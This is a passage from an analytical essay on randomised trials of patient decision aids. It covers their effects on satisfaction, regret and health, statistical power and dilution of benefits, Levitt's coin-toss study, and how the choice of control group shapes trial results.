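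Other trials recorded events such as deaths and strokes, and the reviewers report no significant differences. In a 2004 trial by Auvinen and colleagues with prostate cancer patients, 41 of 104 men in the aid group had died after five years, compared with 33 of 106 in the control group. These counts give a risk ratio of 1.27, with an interval from about 0.87 to 1.83. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from 13% fewer deaths in the aid group to 83% more, so it cannot show that the two groups were equally safe. There is no good reason to think that the aid caused any deaths, and survival without disease after ten years was higher in the aid group.

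### Satisfaction

In the 2017 review, people who used decision aids were at least as satisfied as people who received usual care, both with their decision and with how they made it. The review's tables show one exception, a three-month study of 109 people with heart disease (Bernstein and colleagues, 1998) in which satisfaction rose by 10.5 points in the control group but only 6.2 in the aid group.

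In *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pooled 30 trials with cancer patients. The average effect on satisfaction was 0.03 SD, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.48. They conclude that aids "do not effectively increase decision satisfaction". The average is close to zero, but the interval runs from nearly a medium-sized harm to nearly a medium-sized benefit, so the effect on satisfaction is still unknown, at least for cancer patients. The regret result also has an average near zero, but its interval is narrow enough to rule out effects of that size.

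### Whether chance explains the exceptions

Excluding general health scores, the tables in the 2017 review contain more than 100 comparisons of mood, regret, symptoms and other health outcomes. If aids had no effect on any of these outcomes, about five comparisons would still be statistically significant, split roughly evenly between those favouring the aid and those favouring usual care. Leaving aside one trial's measures of coping style, at least six significant results favour the aid and at least three favour usual care, a few more than expected by chance. But five of the six favouring the aid come from two trials, Lam's and Protheroe's, and results from the same women tend to be correlated.

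Lam's depression result is the hardest to dismiss. A simple correction for many comparisons is to divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by their number. The review lists 11 comparisons of anxiety, depression and regret for this trial, which gives a threshold of about 0.0045. The depression result falls below it, but the two regret results do not. Correcting for all the comparisons in the review lowers the threshold to less than 0.0005, and none of the results in Lam's trial meet it. The effect also appeared oddly late, although women may need most of a year to recover from surgery and find out whether they can live with the choice.

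Protheroe's results are weaker than their P values suggest. Going by the averages and SDs in the review, a difference in anxiety as large as the one at two weeks would arise by chance more than a third of the time in groups of this size. The difference in quality of life would arise about one time in ten. The reported P values of 0.016 and 0.03 are much lower, presumably because the researchers adjusted for the women's starting scores. This adjustment is legitimate and often gives a more precise answer, but both findings depend on it.

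Barry's trial had good results on general health and physical function, but these were two of many outcomes. The SF-36 alone gives eight scores, and the trial also measured symptoms and their impact. All three trials are worth repeating with the promising outcome named in advance. Until then, their results are better treated as leads than as evidence that decision aids make people healthier.

### The outcome that nobody measured

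None of the 105 trials in the 2017 review measured preference-linked health outcomes, that is, whether people experienced the outcomes they wanted and avoided the ones they didn't. The reviewers planned to assess this outcome in the 2024 edition, which added 104 trials. But according to *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare?* (Jordan, 2024), a summary of that edition for Cochrane New Zealand, still no studies had measured it.

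This is a strange gap, because decision aids are meant to help people get what matters to them. Values-choice congruence covers only the choice. A man with an enlarged prostate might choose surgery because he wants to sleep through the night and is willing to risk his sex life. That choice fits his values, but he may still not sleep through the night. A researcher could find out by asking him before treatment what he most hopes for and fears, and asking a year later what happened.

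The measurement would have its own problems. People's priorities change once they have lived with a result, so researchers would have to decide whether to count a patient's wishes before the operation or a year later. The first interview could also weaken the comparison, because asking people in the control group what matters most to them gives them part of the decision aid. Researchers face similar problems when they measure congruence, but they have still measured it in dozens of trials.

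### Whether health outcomes are a fair test

Sepucha and colleagues, writing for the IPDAS Collaboration, argue that decision aids should not be judged by outcomes such as pain, survival and overall quality of life, because patients facing the same reasonable options want different results and luck affects what happens to them. They compare each choice to a bet and write that "the appropriate evaluation of a bet depends on the odds, not the outcome". They conclude that an aid should be judged by whether people get the outcomes they most want and avoid those they most dislike, which the trials have not measured.

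A good decision can turn out badly for a single patient, but a trial compares groups. Complications and lucky recoveries nearly cancel out between large randomised groups. If an aid helps people make better decisions, a large enough trial should therefore find better average results, as long as the researchers score the results by what each person wanted.

Differences in what people want do not cancel out in this way. Imagine a trial with 100 cancer patients in each group. Chemotherapy adds six months of life on average but has severe side effects. Half of each group want more time above all, and half want to avoid the side effects. With usual care, treatment depends on the doctor's habits, and half of the patients with each preference have chemotherapy. With a perfect aid, everyone gets the treatment that suits them.

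| | Usual care | Decision aid |
|---|---|---|
| Have chemotherapy, among those who want more time | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Have chemotherapy, among those who want to avoid side effects | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Have chemotherapy, in total | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Average life gained | 3 months | 3 months |
| Have the treatment that suits them | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The aid has doubled the number of people with the right treatment without changing average survival or the average burden of side effects. A trial with a million people would give the same result, so the IPDAS argument succeeds on this point.

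Average survival also can't show whether an aid matches people to treatments badly. Suppose a terrible aid confused everyone, so that all the people who wanted more time refused chemotherapy and all the others had it. Average survival would again be three months longer than with no chemotherapy, the same as with usual care. The 2017 reviewers conclude that aids have no adverse effects on health outcomes, but an aid could do this kind of harm without changing average survival.

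Average health outcomes are still worth measuring when an aid moves people towards one option. In the 2017 review, people who used aids were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, although the confidence interval just reached no difference (risk ratio 0.86, 0.75 to 1.00). They were also 12% less likely to choose PSA screening and 65% more likely to start a new diabetes drug. Researchers should check how forgoing the operation or test affects people's health, even if their choices match their values.

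The argument is much weaker for regret, depression and life satisfaction. An extra month of survival counts as a gain for everyone, whether or not they wanted it, but people use their own standards to answer a question such as whether they made the right decision. In the imaginary trial, someone who dreaded side effects should feel less regret if they avoided them, and so should someone who wanted more time if they got it. Both would lower the average regret score, so if aids greatly improve the match between people and treatments, some of that improvement should appear in the scores.

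Quality-of-life questionnaires can combine outcomes that people value differently with outcomes that nobody wants. The SF-36, for example, asks whether people can climb stairs, which matters a great deal to some and hardly at all to others, and also how often they have felt downhearted. *Is quality of life a suitable measure of patient decision aid effectiveness?* (2018) re-examined trials from the 2017 review because it was unclear whether such questionnaires are suitable for evaluating decision aids.

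## Why a better-informed choice may not raise well-being

Decision aids improve knowledge, but several more things have to happen before that knowledge improves well-being. For example, a man with an enlarged prostate may be considering surgery so that he can sleep through the night. To benefit from an aid, he must choose differently than he would have without it, go through with the choice, get a different result from it, and still feel the difference when a researcher contacts him months later. If any of these steps fails, his well-being will probably stay the same.

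### Whether people choose differently

The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* gives pooled results for six choices.

| Option | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major elective surgery | 0.86 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 18 |
| PSA test | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 10 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 1.12 | 0.95 to 1.31 | 10 |
| Genetic test for breast cancer risk | 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.38 | 3 |
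| Prenatal testing | 0.99 | 0.91 to 1.09 | 2 |
| New diabetes drug | 1.65 | 1.06 to 2.56 | 4 |

The surgery result becomes statistically significant (0.84, interval 0.73 to 0.97) if one leaves out a trial with women whose genes put them at high risk of breast cancer. Dropping a trial after seeing its results is usually a bad sign, but the reviewers think too few of these women were having preventive surgery, so better information would lead more of them to choose it. In trials on back surgery or hysterectomy, many people in the control group chose an operation, perhaps because they overestimated its benefits. Averaging over both kinds of decision hides the fact that better information can increase surgery in one and reduce it in the other.

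Aids made no clear difference to many other decisions, including those about chemotherapy for advanced bowel cancer, drugs for osteoporosis, birth control, and how to give birth after a caesarean. Some changes were large. In a 2012 trial by Hess and colleagues, 58% of people who came to an emergency department with chest pain had a stress test after using an aid, compared with 77% in the control group. Thomson and colleagues (2007) tested an aid for people with an irregular heartbeat. In the aid group, 4 of 16 people started the blood thinner warfarin, compared with 15 of 16 in the control group, where practice recommendations guided the decision.

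Most of the trials were too small to detect important differences in choice, so "no difference" often means only that the researchers could not tell whether there was one. Totals can also stay the same while individuals change their minds, as in the imaginary chemotherapy trial. In a 2005 trial by Miller and colleagues, women at higher risk of breast cancer became keener on genetic testing after using an aid, while women at average risk became less keen. Much of this change would not have shown up in a count of how many women wanted the test.

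The pooled results suggest that many people would have chosen the same option without a decision aid, and those people can't gain from a better choice. The results don't prove that aids leave most choices unchanged.

### Whether people carry out the choice

Only 16 of the 105 trials in the 2017 review measured adherence, which means sticking to a choice or continuing with a treatment. Ten checked whether people kept to their original choice, and eight found no difference between the groups. In one of the other two, Mathers and colleagues (2012) asked people with type 2 diabetes whether they had changed their minds about starting insulin. Six months after the decision, 68.1% of the aid group had kept to their choice, compared with 56.3% of the control group. In the other, Montori and colleagues (2011) used pharmacy records to follow people who had chosen an osteoporosis drug. Everyone in the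 aid group took it on more than 80% of the prescribed days, compared with 74% of the control group.

Ten trials, four of them already mentioned, measured whether people continued with their treatment. Seven found no difference, two found better adherence with the aid and one found worse. In the trial that found worse adherence, patients given the aid had medication for 97.5% of days, compared with 100% for the others, a difference that hardly matters.

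Some of these trials had little chance of finding an improvement. In one, more than 90% of long-term aspirin users decided to stay on aspirin. Many of the trials also relied on people's own reports. *Shared decision making for patients with type 2 diabetes* describes two trials of an aid about statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. In the first, people who used the aid were much more likely to report taking their statins at three months (odds ratio 3.4, interval 1.5 to 7.5). Another group repeated the trial and found no difference at six months. An aid for choosing a diabetes drug likewise improved knowledge but had no effect on adherence or on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months.

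Research on shared decision making, in which clinician and patient choose together with or without an aid, has had similar results. *Improving medication adherence in type 2 diabetes* (2025) cites a 23-study review that found moderate evidence of no effect on whether people take their medication. The 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* still calls for more studies of adherence.

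However, an aid can make people better off without improving adherence. If seven in ten people in both groups do what they chose, people will still act on about seven in ten of the choices the aid changed. Ordinary adherence would therefore reduce the benefit by about 30% but not remove it. Someone who changes their mind may also be making a second good decision, for example by stopping a drug because the side effects are worse than expected.

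### Whether the choice leads to a different result

The 2017 reviewers were not surprised that aids had little effect on health. Developers often write aids for decisions in which no option is clearly better for health. Men with early prostate cancer, for example, may choose between surgery, which carries a higher risk of impotence, and radiation, which carries a higher risk of long-term bowel irritation.

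This explains why average health stays the same. Whether it also explains the results for well-being depends on why the options are equal on average. If they are nearly the same for everyone, like two brands of the same drug, choosing well can't do much good. But if each is much better for some people, the choice still matters. A man who cares a great deal about sex and has no other strong preference could gain a lot by choosing radiation.

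With screening, the outcomes that matter are also rare. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 men choose PSA testing under usual care. With the pooled risk ratio of 0.88, an aid would reduce this to 440. The Healthwise PSA tool estimates that about 27 of every 1,000 men tested may have treatment they do not need. If that figure applied to the 60 men who no longer chose testing, the aid would spare one or two of them needless treatment over 13 years. Those men might be far better off, but the average well-being of all 1,000 would change too little for an ordinary trial to detect.

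A related problem with aids for preventive treatment is that the benefit may take years to appear. More people start a diabetes drug after using an aid, but avoiding a stroke 15 years later doesn't make them happier at six months.

### Whether people can predict how they will feel

When people say what matters to them, they are partly predicting their own feelings, which psychologists call affective forecasting. A patient who rates incontinence as the worst possible outcome, for example, is guessing what living with it would be like. According to *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people usually know whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but they tend to overestimate how strongly. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* uses the term impact bias for overestimating both the strength and the duration of future feelings.

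People get used to new situations, which is one reason their feelings fade sooner than they expect. This adaptation could weaken the benefit of a decision aid in two ways. A patient who does not foresee that he will adapt to a side effect may give up a useful treatment to avoid it. His choice would match his stated values, so a trial would count it as a success. A patient may also choose well but adapt so fully that, a year later, he would have been equally content with the other option.

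An exaggerated forecast leads to a bad choice only when the error is larger for one option than for the other. If someone overestimates the misery of two side effects by the same amount, they still rank them in the same order. People can also underestimate how bad something will be. In its introduction, *Divergent directions of bias* (2026) gives the example of patients with kidney failure, who may underestimate how tiring and disruptive dialysis becomes after months of treatment. This example is not one of the paper's results, but people plausibly adapt less well to a burden that keeps coming back.

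The evidence for impact bias is also less secure than it seems. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* describes the bias as robust but notes that recent work has found methodological problems in some of the studies behind it. For example, if researchers ask people how they will feel about losing an election and later ask how they feel in general, the answers will differ even if the forecast was right. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) points out that several studies of accuracy concern specific, often rare events, such as election results.

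Forecasts may also be good enough to be useful. In *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people forecast the intensity of their emotions more accurately than their frequency or duration. People also said they relied most on intensity when making decisions. Medical students who forecast intensity well were more satisfied with their hospital training programmes several months later. This is only a correlation, and students who forecast their feelings well may differ in other ways.

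Doctors can be wrong about patients' feelings too. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* opens with an anecdote about two equally effective drug schedules for kidney cancer. One had three ten-day courses, each followed by two months of rest, and the other had 30 consecutive days of treatment. Patients preferred the 30 days because they wanted to get the suffering over with, but doctors thought it inhumane to give them no breaks. We can't tell from the anecdote who was right, because nobody in it measured how patients felt under each schedule.

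Decision aid trials have the same gap. To test whether forecasting errors explain the weak results, researchers would need to record what patients expect to feel under each option and compare it with what they feel later. The general evidence suggests such errors are likely, but it doesn't show how often they lead patients to choose the wrong treatment.

### Whether researchers could have missed a benefit

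Aids may make people feel better without the trials detecting it, possibly because some trials used general questionnaires. Three of the trials in the 2017 review used the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and low mood, or its 0–100 rating of overall health, and none found a difference. The EQ-5D has no question about bladder control or sex, so it could easily miss what matters most to a man choosing a prostate treatment.

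If this were the main problem, questionnaires about a particular condition should detect effects more often. Only one of the seven trials that used them, Protheroe's, found a significant effect, while three of the 11 trials that measured general health had at least one significant result. There are too few trials to tell which kind of questionnaire works better.

People may also have had good scores already, which would leave little room for improvement. The 2017 reviewers suggest this as a reason for the weak results on satisfaction. They add that people may say they are satisfied because it is more comfortable than doubting a choice they can't undo. Regret was already low in Légaré's trial, where the control group scored 7.6 out of 100, so even an aid that removed all regret could have improved the average by less than 0.5 SD. Lam's control group scored about 24, which left more room for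 improvement, and Lam did find a reduction. But good starting scores can't explain the quality of life results among patients who were clearly unwell, such as the women in Protheroe's control group, who scored only 50.9 out of 100.

Short follow-up is harder to judge because it could hide a benefit or exaggerate it. A patient two weeks after surgery may still be in pain, so a good choice can look like a bad one. But if people adapt, a difference at three months may have vanished by 12 months. Trials that measured anxiety at six months or a year found no significant difference, but there were only a few. Researchers could distinguish benefits that appear slowly from those that fade by measuring well-being both soon after recovery and a year later.

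### How a real benefit gets diluted

Even if every step worked for some people, the average benefit could be too small to detect. When an aid works by helping people reach a better option, the average gain is:

average gain = extra share of people who reach a better-matched option × benefit of the better match

The following inputs are illustrative. Suppose that 24.8 of every 100 people reach a well-matched option with usual care. If an aid multiplied this by 1.75, which is the ratio for informed, values-congruent choices in the 2024 review, the number would rise to 43.4. That is 18.6 extra people per 100. Suppose also that a better match improves a person's well-being by 0.3 SD, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 62% of it. Then:

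0.186 × 0.3 SD = 0.056 SD

The other 81.4 people gain nothing because the aid did not change how well their option suited them. The average gain would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 52nd percentile.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect, d, in SD units:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is d. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. For an effect of 0.056 SD, the formula gives about 5,000 people per group, or 10,000 in total. By comparison, the 105 trials in the 2017 review had 31,043 participants combined.

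Because the formula squares the effect, small changes to the inputs make a big difference:

| Extra people per 100 with a better match | Benefit to each (SD) | Average gain (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.015 | about 70,000 |
| 18.6 | 0.3 | 0.056 | about 5,000 |
| 18.6 | 0.5 | 0.093 | about 1,800 |
| 18.6 | 1.0 | 0.186 | about 450 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.15 | about 700 |

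The figure of 18.6 is probably too high, because a person can pass the combined measure of informed choice by learning more and still choosing the same option as before. That person does not get a better match.

The trials in the 2024 review had 515 participants on average. A trial with about 258 people in each group would have only a 10% chance of detecting a gain of 0.056 SD, so failing to detect one would be very weak evidence against a gain of that size.

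Pooling trials gives a more precise estimate, but not precise enough to distinguish a diluted benefit of 0.056 SD from no benefit. The average reduction in regret in the 2024 review was about 0.08 SD, with an interval from a benefit of about 0.19 SD to a harm of about 0.04 SD, which includes both possibilities. *A systematic review of shared decision making training programs for general practitioners* found similar results for training doctors to involve patients in decisions. The average effect was 0.05 SD on mental health scales, 0.08 on physical health scales and 0.04 on overall quality of life. All three intervals included zero, and the training was not a decision aid, so this is weak support for a small benefit.

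The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt the most impressive results. Lam found a difference in depression of about 0.4 SD between the groups. If this came only from an extra 18.6 women per 100 having an operation that suited them better, each of those women would have to gain more than 2 SD. Few treatments for depression work that well. Either much of Lam's result was luck, or the aid helped women in some way that did not depend on which operation they had. For example, feeling in control of the decision could benefit everyone who used the aid, so the average effect would not be diluted.

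### Major decisions settled by a coin toss

The figure of 0.3 SD is a guess, and it would be far too high if finely balanced choices made no difference to happiness. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, tested this with decisions outside medicine. In 2013 he opened a website where people struggling with a choice could toss a virtual coin to decide whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. In most cases, heads meant making the change and tails meant not making it. People made 22,511 usable tosses, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. People outside the study rated the importance of each type of decision.

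Some people followed the coin toss, although they didn't have to. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, people whose toss favoured a change were 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made one by the six-month survey. Each person also saw a randomly chosen fact about their decision, such as a rise in job openings, and which fact they saw had no significant effect on what they did. The fact was only one sentence, much less than a decision aid provides, but the result suggests that information doesn't always change behaviour.

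Comparing people who changed with people who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups differ in age, income and much else. Levitt therefore used the coin, which was random:

effect of changing = (mean happiness after heads − mean happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, the estimated effect at six months was 2.15 points on a ten-point happiness scale (standard error 0.65, 95% interval about 0.9 to 3.4). For less important decisions, such as dyeing one's hair, it was close to zero. (The article also describes the scale as having seven points, but this must be a mistake, because one of the reported averages is 7.2.) *Heads or Tails*, Levitt's 2016 working paper, puts the effect for important decisions at about one standard deviation.

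If the options had been equally good for these people, changing should have made no difference on average. Levitt concludes that people are too cautious about major changes. A choice can feel evenly balanced even when one option is better.

The effect is diluted here too, because only an extra 11.2 people per 100 made the change. The average difference between the heads and tails groups was therefore about 0.24 points, or 0.11 SD. By the formula above, a trial would need about 1,250 people per group to detect this difference. Levitt's six-month analysis of important decisions included 2,874 people, or roughly 1,440 per group.

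At two months, the estimated effect was only 0.55 points, with a standard error of 0.50. The coin influenced only changes that people made in those two months, so the benefit seems to have grown after the change instead of fading through adaptation. A trial that stopped at two months would have missed it. People who were already happier than average gained about as much as everyone else, so high starting scores do not seem to have hidden a benefit.

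There are good reasons to be wary of the size of the effect. Most participants came through media connected with *Freakonomics*. They were mostly young, male and well educated, and were willing to use a coin toss to help decide about their marriage or career. Many never answered the later survey, some because the study ended before it was due. Levitt used reports from friends and relatives to check who was missing. At six months, 75% of people who had followed the coin answered, compared with 68% of those who had not. Levitt estimates that this difference accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months, and acknowledges that it could bias the happiness estimate in either direction.

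The method also magnifies small errors, because dividing by 0.112 multiplies any difference between the heads and tails groups by about nine. If people who got heads rated themselves 0.1 points happier because they thought Levitt hoped for that answer, the estimated effect would rise by about 0.9 points. Levitt repeated the analysis using friends' ratings of participants' happiness, but the standard error at the later survey was nearly three points, too large for the check to be useful.

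Results for single decisions are even less reliable. Quitting a job appeared to raise happiness by 5.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, but the interval ran from about 0.7 to 9.7, and the largest possible rise on that scale is nine points. The estimated effect of moving house was 56 points at two months, because the coin had almost no influence on who moved, so Levitt was dividing by a number close to zero.

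The working paper also reports separate results for people who were unsure beforehand whether they would make the change and people who thought it likely or unlikely. The unsure group is the best test of a finely balanced choice. Its estimated gain was 1.8 points, but the interval runs from a loss of about 0.4 to a gain of 4.0. The other group's estimated gain was 2.7 points, and the interval excludes zero.

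## What the control group does and what it rules out

Everyone in Levitt's study tossed a virtual coin, and only the result differed. Researchers who test a decision aid or a chatbot can't arrange such a clean comparison, because the people who don't get the tool have to do something else, even if they only wait. The same tool can look very effective in one trial and useless in another, depending on what the control group does.

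### Nothing, or a waiting list

In the simplest design, the control group gets nothing, or joins a waiting list and gets the tool when the trial ends. This tests whether people are better off with the tool than without it.

Suppose researchers are testing an aid for people considering knee surgery. Knee pain comes and goes, and people are most likely to join a trial when it is at its worst, so many of them will feel better three months later whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Filling in questionnaires, talking to the trial's staff and knowing that researchers are watching can also affect how people feel. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, a control group that gets nothing is enough to rule out these explanations, because they apply to both groups.

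The control group can't rule out explanations that apply only to the people given the aid. They know they have received something and may expect it to help. They have also spent half an hour thinking about their knees, which might help them whatever the aid contains.

A waiting list can also make a treatment look better than it is. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. The average effect of therapy was 0.95 SD in trials with a waiting list (95% interval 0.85 to 1.04) and 0.63 SD in trials with usual care (0.55 to 0.71). The therapy groups improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but people receiving usual care improved by 0.64 SD during the trial and people on waiting lists by only 0.37 SD. That difference of 0.27 SD accounts for most of the gap between the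 two effects.

One possible reason is that people who know therapy is coming put off changing anything until it starts. Another is that usual care for depression often includes real treatment. Only three of the 333 trials had both kinds of control group, so the comparison is mostly between different trials with different patients. However, the gap remained after Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for differences in recruitment, type of therapy and other features.

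### Usual care

Usual care is the right comparison for a hospital considering a decision aid, because the hospital wants to know whether its patients would do better with the aid than they do now. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* (Edmond, Turk and colleagues, 2018) describes this comparison as a test of whether adding something to existing care improves results.

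Comparing an intervention with standard care can't show which part of the intervention helped. In *HELP*, a German trial for people with lung cancer, one group gets a decision aid and a coaching session, and the other has only the standard consultation with a doctor. If the first group does better, the reason could be the aid, the coaching or an extra conversation with someone sympathetic.

Usual care also differs between clinics, and an aid will add less where doctors already hand out good leaflets and have time to talk. The 2024 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* defines usual care even more broadly, to include general information, risk assessments, summaries of clinical guidelines for patients, placebo material (such as information on another topic) and no intervention at all. The review's average effects therefore combine several different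 comparisons. For example, its finding that aids make no difference to regret can't show whether an aid reduces regret compared with no intervention but not compared with a leaflet.

In a trial of AI advice, usual care might include AI advice. A third of American adults in the Pew survey use chatbots for health, so many people in a usual-care control group would probably ask one about their problem. The trial would then partly compare one chatbot with another, and any benefit would look smaller. Edmond and colleagues mention that a trial can restrict usual care, for example by barring a certain drug. Researchers could similarly ask a control group to avoid chatbots, although they would have trouble enforcing this.

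### General information

To find out whether an aid does more than an ordinary leaflet, researchers can give the control group a leaflet. Reder and Kolip did this in their mammography trial, where both groups received the screening programme's brochure.

The amount of information given to control groups varies a lot. *A single-blind randomised controlled trial of the effects of a web-based decision* describes a trial of an aid on testing oneself for diabetes and high cholesterol. The control group saw general information about self-testing but nothing on either condition, and participants did not know which version they had. This gives some protection against differences in expectation. But the researchers wanted the largest possible contrast between the groups, so they had already shown everyone the same general information in the first questionnaire, which left the control group with almost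 nothing new to learn.

*Factors explaining the heterogeneity of effects of patient decision aids on knowledge* (Gentles, Stacey and colleagues, 2013) checked whether the amount of information given to the control group changes the results, using 17 trials that had measured how accurately people judged the chances of different outcomes. In seven trials, the control group received only usual care. In eight, it also received general material, such as background on the disease. In the other two, it received something close to a simple decision aid, which described the outcomes of each option without giving probabilities.

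Gentles and colleagues expected a smaller effect in trials where the control group had more information, but the type of control made no significant difference (P = 0.11). If anything, the effect was larger in those trials. The median risk ratio, based on the figures for each trial, was 1.37 with usual care and about 1.9 with general information.

This is weak evidence that the choice of control doesn't matter. Seventeen trials are few for this analysis, and one of the three categories had only two trials. None of the control groups' material gave the probabilities, so no control group had any help with the outcome measured. The analysis did not cover how worried or well supported people feel, which a general leaflet could still affect.

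The control group's knowledge made a much clearer difference. The share of the group who gave accurate answers ranged from 8% to 77% between trials, and it accounted for about half of the variation in the aids' effect. Where half of the control group knew the answers, the expected risk ratio was only 1.4. This is partly arithmetic, because the ratio can't be higher than 2 if half of the control group is already right. But Gentles and colleagues found the pattern using odds ratios, which have no such ceiling, so aids seem to teach people most when they know little to begin with.

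### An activity that takes the same time

An attention-matched control involves as much time and contact as the tool but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. If the tool still does better, time and contact are unlikely to be the reason.

It is fairly easy to give a control group a lookalike version of an app. *A smartphone application for treating depressive symptoms* is the protocol for a trial of HeadGear, an app that teaches skills from two psychological therapies. The control group gets an app with the same name and almost the same look, but without the skills training. Users don't know which version they have.

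The details of the control can greatly narrow what a trial can test. *A Mobile Self-Assessment and Referral Platform for Family Caregivers* describes a trial of an app that recommends articles to people who look after a relative with dementia. The control group reads articles from an online folder on the same schedule, two a week for six weeks. The folder contains most of the app's articles, but they aren't tailored to the reader's needs. Because both groups read the articles, the trial can show whether personalised delivery helps but not whether the articles themselves do.

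Researchers rarely use attention controls in decision aid trials. Chen and colleagues pooled 30 trials with cancer patients, of which four had an attention control and 26 had usual care. They compared results by delivery method, cancer type and region, but not by type of control. Auyeung and colleagues also matched for time in their depression trial, where the control group searched the web. Luettgau and colleagues used a similar design to test AI advice, and their control group had a conversation about hobbies.

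### When the control helps too

People will only take a control activity seriously if it seems worthwhile, and one that does may also help them. Edmond and colleagues warn that researchers who try to make a control credible may accidentally include active ingredients, especially if they don't know exactly how the treatment works.

The HeadGear control keeps the app's mood monitor and encourages people to use it every day. Some users may feel better simply because they notice what affects their mood. One of Chen's four attention controls was browsing a National Cancer Institute website about clinical trials. Browsing the site takes up time, but it also provides information, one of the main things a decision aid offers.

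*A Process Evaluation of Intervention Delivery* describes a more carefully designed control group, in a rehabilitation trial for cancer survivors. Both groups talked to a coach every week. People in the treatment group chose activities and set goals, while people in the control group chose topics such as exercise or fatigue and went through educational material. The coaches avoided asking the control group how they would use the information, because making plans was part of the treatment being tested. People in the control group could still make plans on their own, such as deciding to go for a walk after reading about exercise.

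A fair placebo is harder to design when the treatment is a conversation. *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo* lists features that most talking therapies share, including an empathetic practitioner, an explanation of how the therapy works and some expression of hope. A fair placebo would need all of these but none of the particular therapy's techniques, and researchers seldom manage that. Enck and Zipfel (2019), in *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*, argue that contact with the therapist is part of the treatment in psychotherapy, although drug researchers treat it as a nuisance in their trials.

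Enck and Zipfel also describe a trial in which people with irritable bowel syndrome received sham acupuncture. Some of the acupuncturists had a scripted 20-minute conversation with the patient, of a kind normal in psychotherapy. This doubled the response to the sham treatment on most measures. If talking can have that much effect, then when a trial gives both groups a conversation, the difference between them leaves out a real benefit.

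### Why equal time is not enough

A good placebo pill leads both groups in a drug trial to expect the same benefit, but someone who has spent ten hours on a memory course knows which treatment they received. Boot, Simons and colleagues argue in *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (2013) that researchers can credit a treatment with a better result only if the control group expected to improve just as much. They add that hardly any psychological trials meet this condition.

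Boot and colleagues' main example is research on whether action video games improve attention and perception. In these trials, the control group plays a calmer game for the same number of hours. The University of Illinois news release *Placebo effect largely ignored in psychological intervention studies* describes how they tested whether people expect the same benefits from both kinds of game. In two surveys of 200 people each, participants watched a short video of either an action game (*Unreal Tournament*) or a typical control game (*Tetris* or *The Sims*). They then saw the tests from the training trials and said whether playing that game would improve their scores. People who had watched the action game expected larger gains on exactly the tests where the trials had found larger gains.

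This doesn't prove that expectations caused the gains. People may expect a fast game to sharpen their attention because it does, in which case their predictions would match the results anyway. But the trials can't show which explanation is correct, even though both groups played for the same time.

Researchers can deal with differences in expectation between groups in several ways. They can describe the activities to separate people beforehand and choose a control that raises the same expectations as the treatment. They can lead the control group to expect the larger benefit, so that any effect of expectation favours the control. Edmond and colleagues recommend asking participants what they expect before treatment and how credible they found it afterwards. Few researchers do this. Of the 19 studies of computerised brain training in *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive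 Training Studies*, nine had an active control and four measured expectations.

In a trial of AI advice, people who discuss their debts with a chatbot will probably expect to feel better about them, while a control group that chats about gardening has no reason to. If the advice group reports higher well-being, this difference in expectation could explain it. It also makes a finding of no difference more convincing, because the advice group did no better despite expecting to. However, high expectations could also lower reported well-being if the advice disappoints people.

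### A rival tool

Once there is good evidence that decision aids work, it becomes more useful to know which kind works best. To find out, researchers give each group a different aid.

In the 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, aids raised knowledge by 13.34 points out of 100 compared with usual care (42 trials). Detailed aids raised it by 5.52 points compared with simple ones (19 trials). The second gain is smaller because people in the control group had also learned something from the simple aids. The extra detail sometimes changed choices too. Women given a detailed aid were 27% less likely to choose hormone therapy for the menopause than women given a simple one (risk ratio 0.73, interval 0.55 to 0.98; three trials).

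The reviewers removed 28 of the 2017 edition's trials, all of which compared detailed aids with simple ones. The remaining trials are easier to summarise, but they are less useful to someone who has already decided to use an aid and wants to know how long it should be.

A tie between two tools is hard to interpret, because both may work equally well or neither may work at all. If two chatbots left people equally happy, the trial would not show whether either had made them happier than they would have been without a chatbot.

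### How much the control can change the result

*Outcomes of Psychological Therapies for Prisoners With Mental Health Problems* gives separate averages for three kinds of control.

| Control group | Average effect of therapy (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.77 | 0.50 to 1.03 |
| Waiting list | 0.71 | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| Active treatment | 0.21 | 0.01 to 0.42 |

By Cohen's rule of thumb, therapy for prisoners has close to a large effect or a small one, depending on the comparison. The results for no treatment and a waiting list are almost the same, so they give no sign that waiting is worse than getting nothing. But *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites a review by Mohr and colleagues in which effects on depression were larger with waiting lists than with no treatment.

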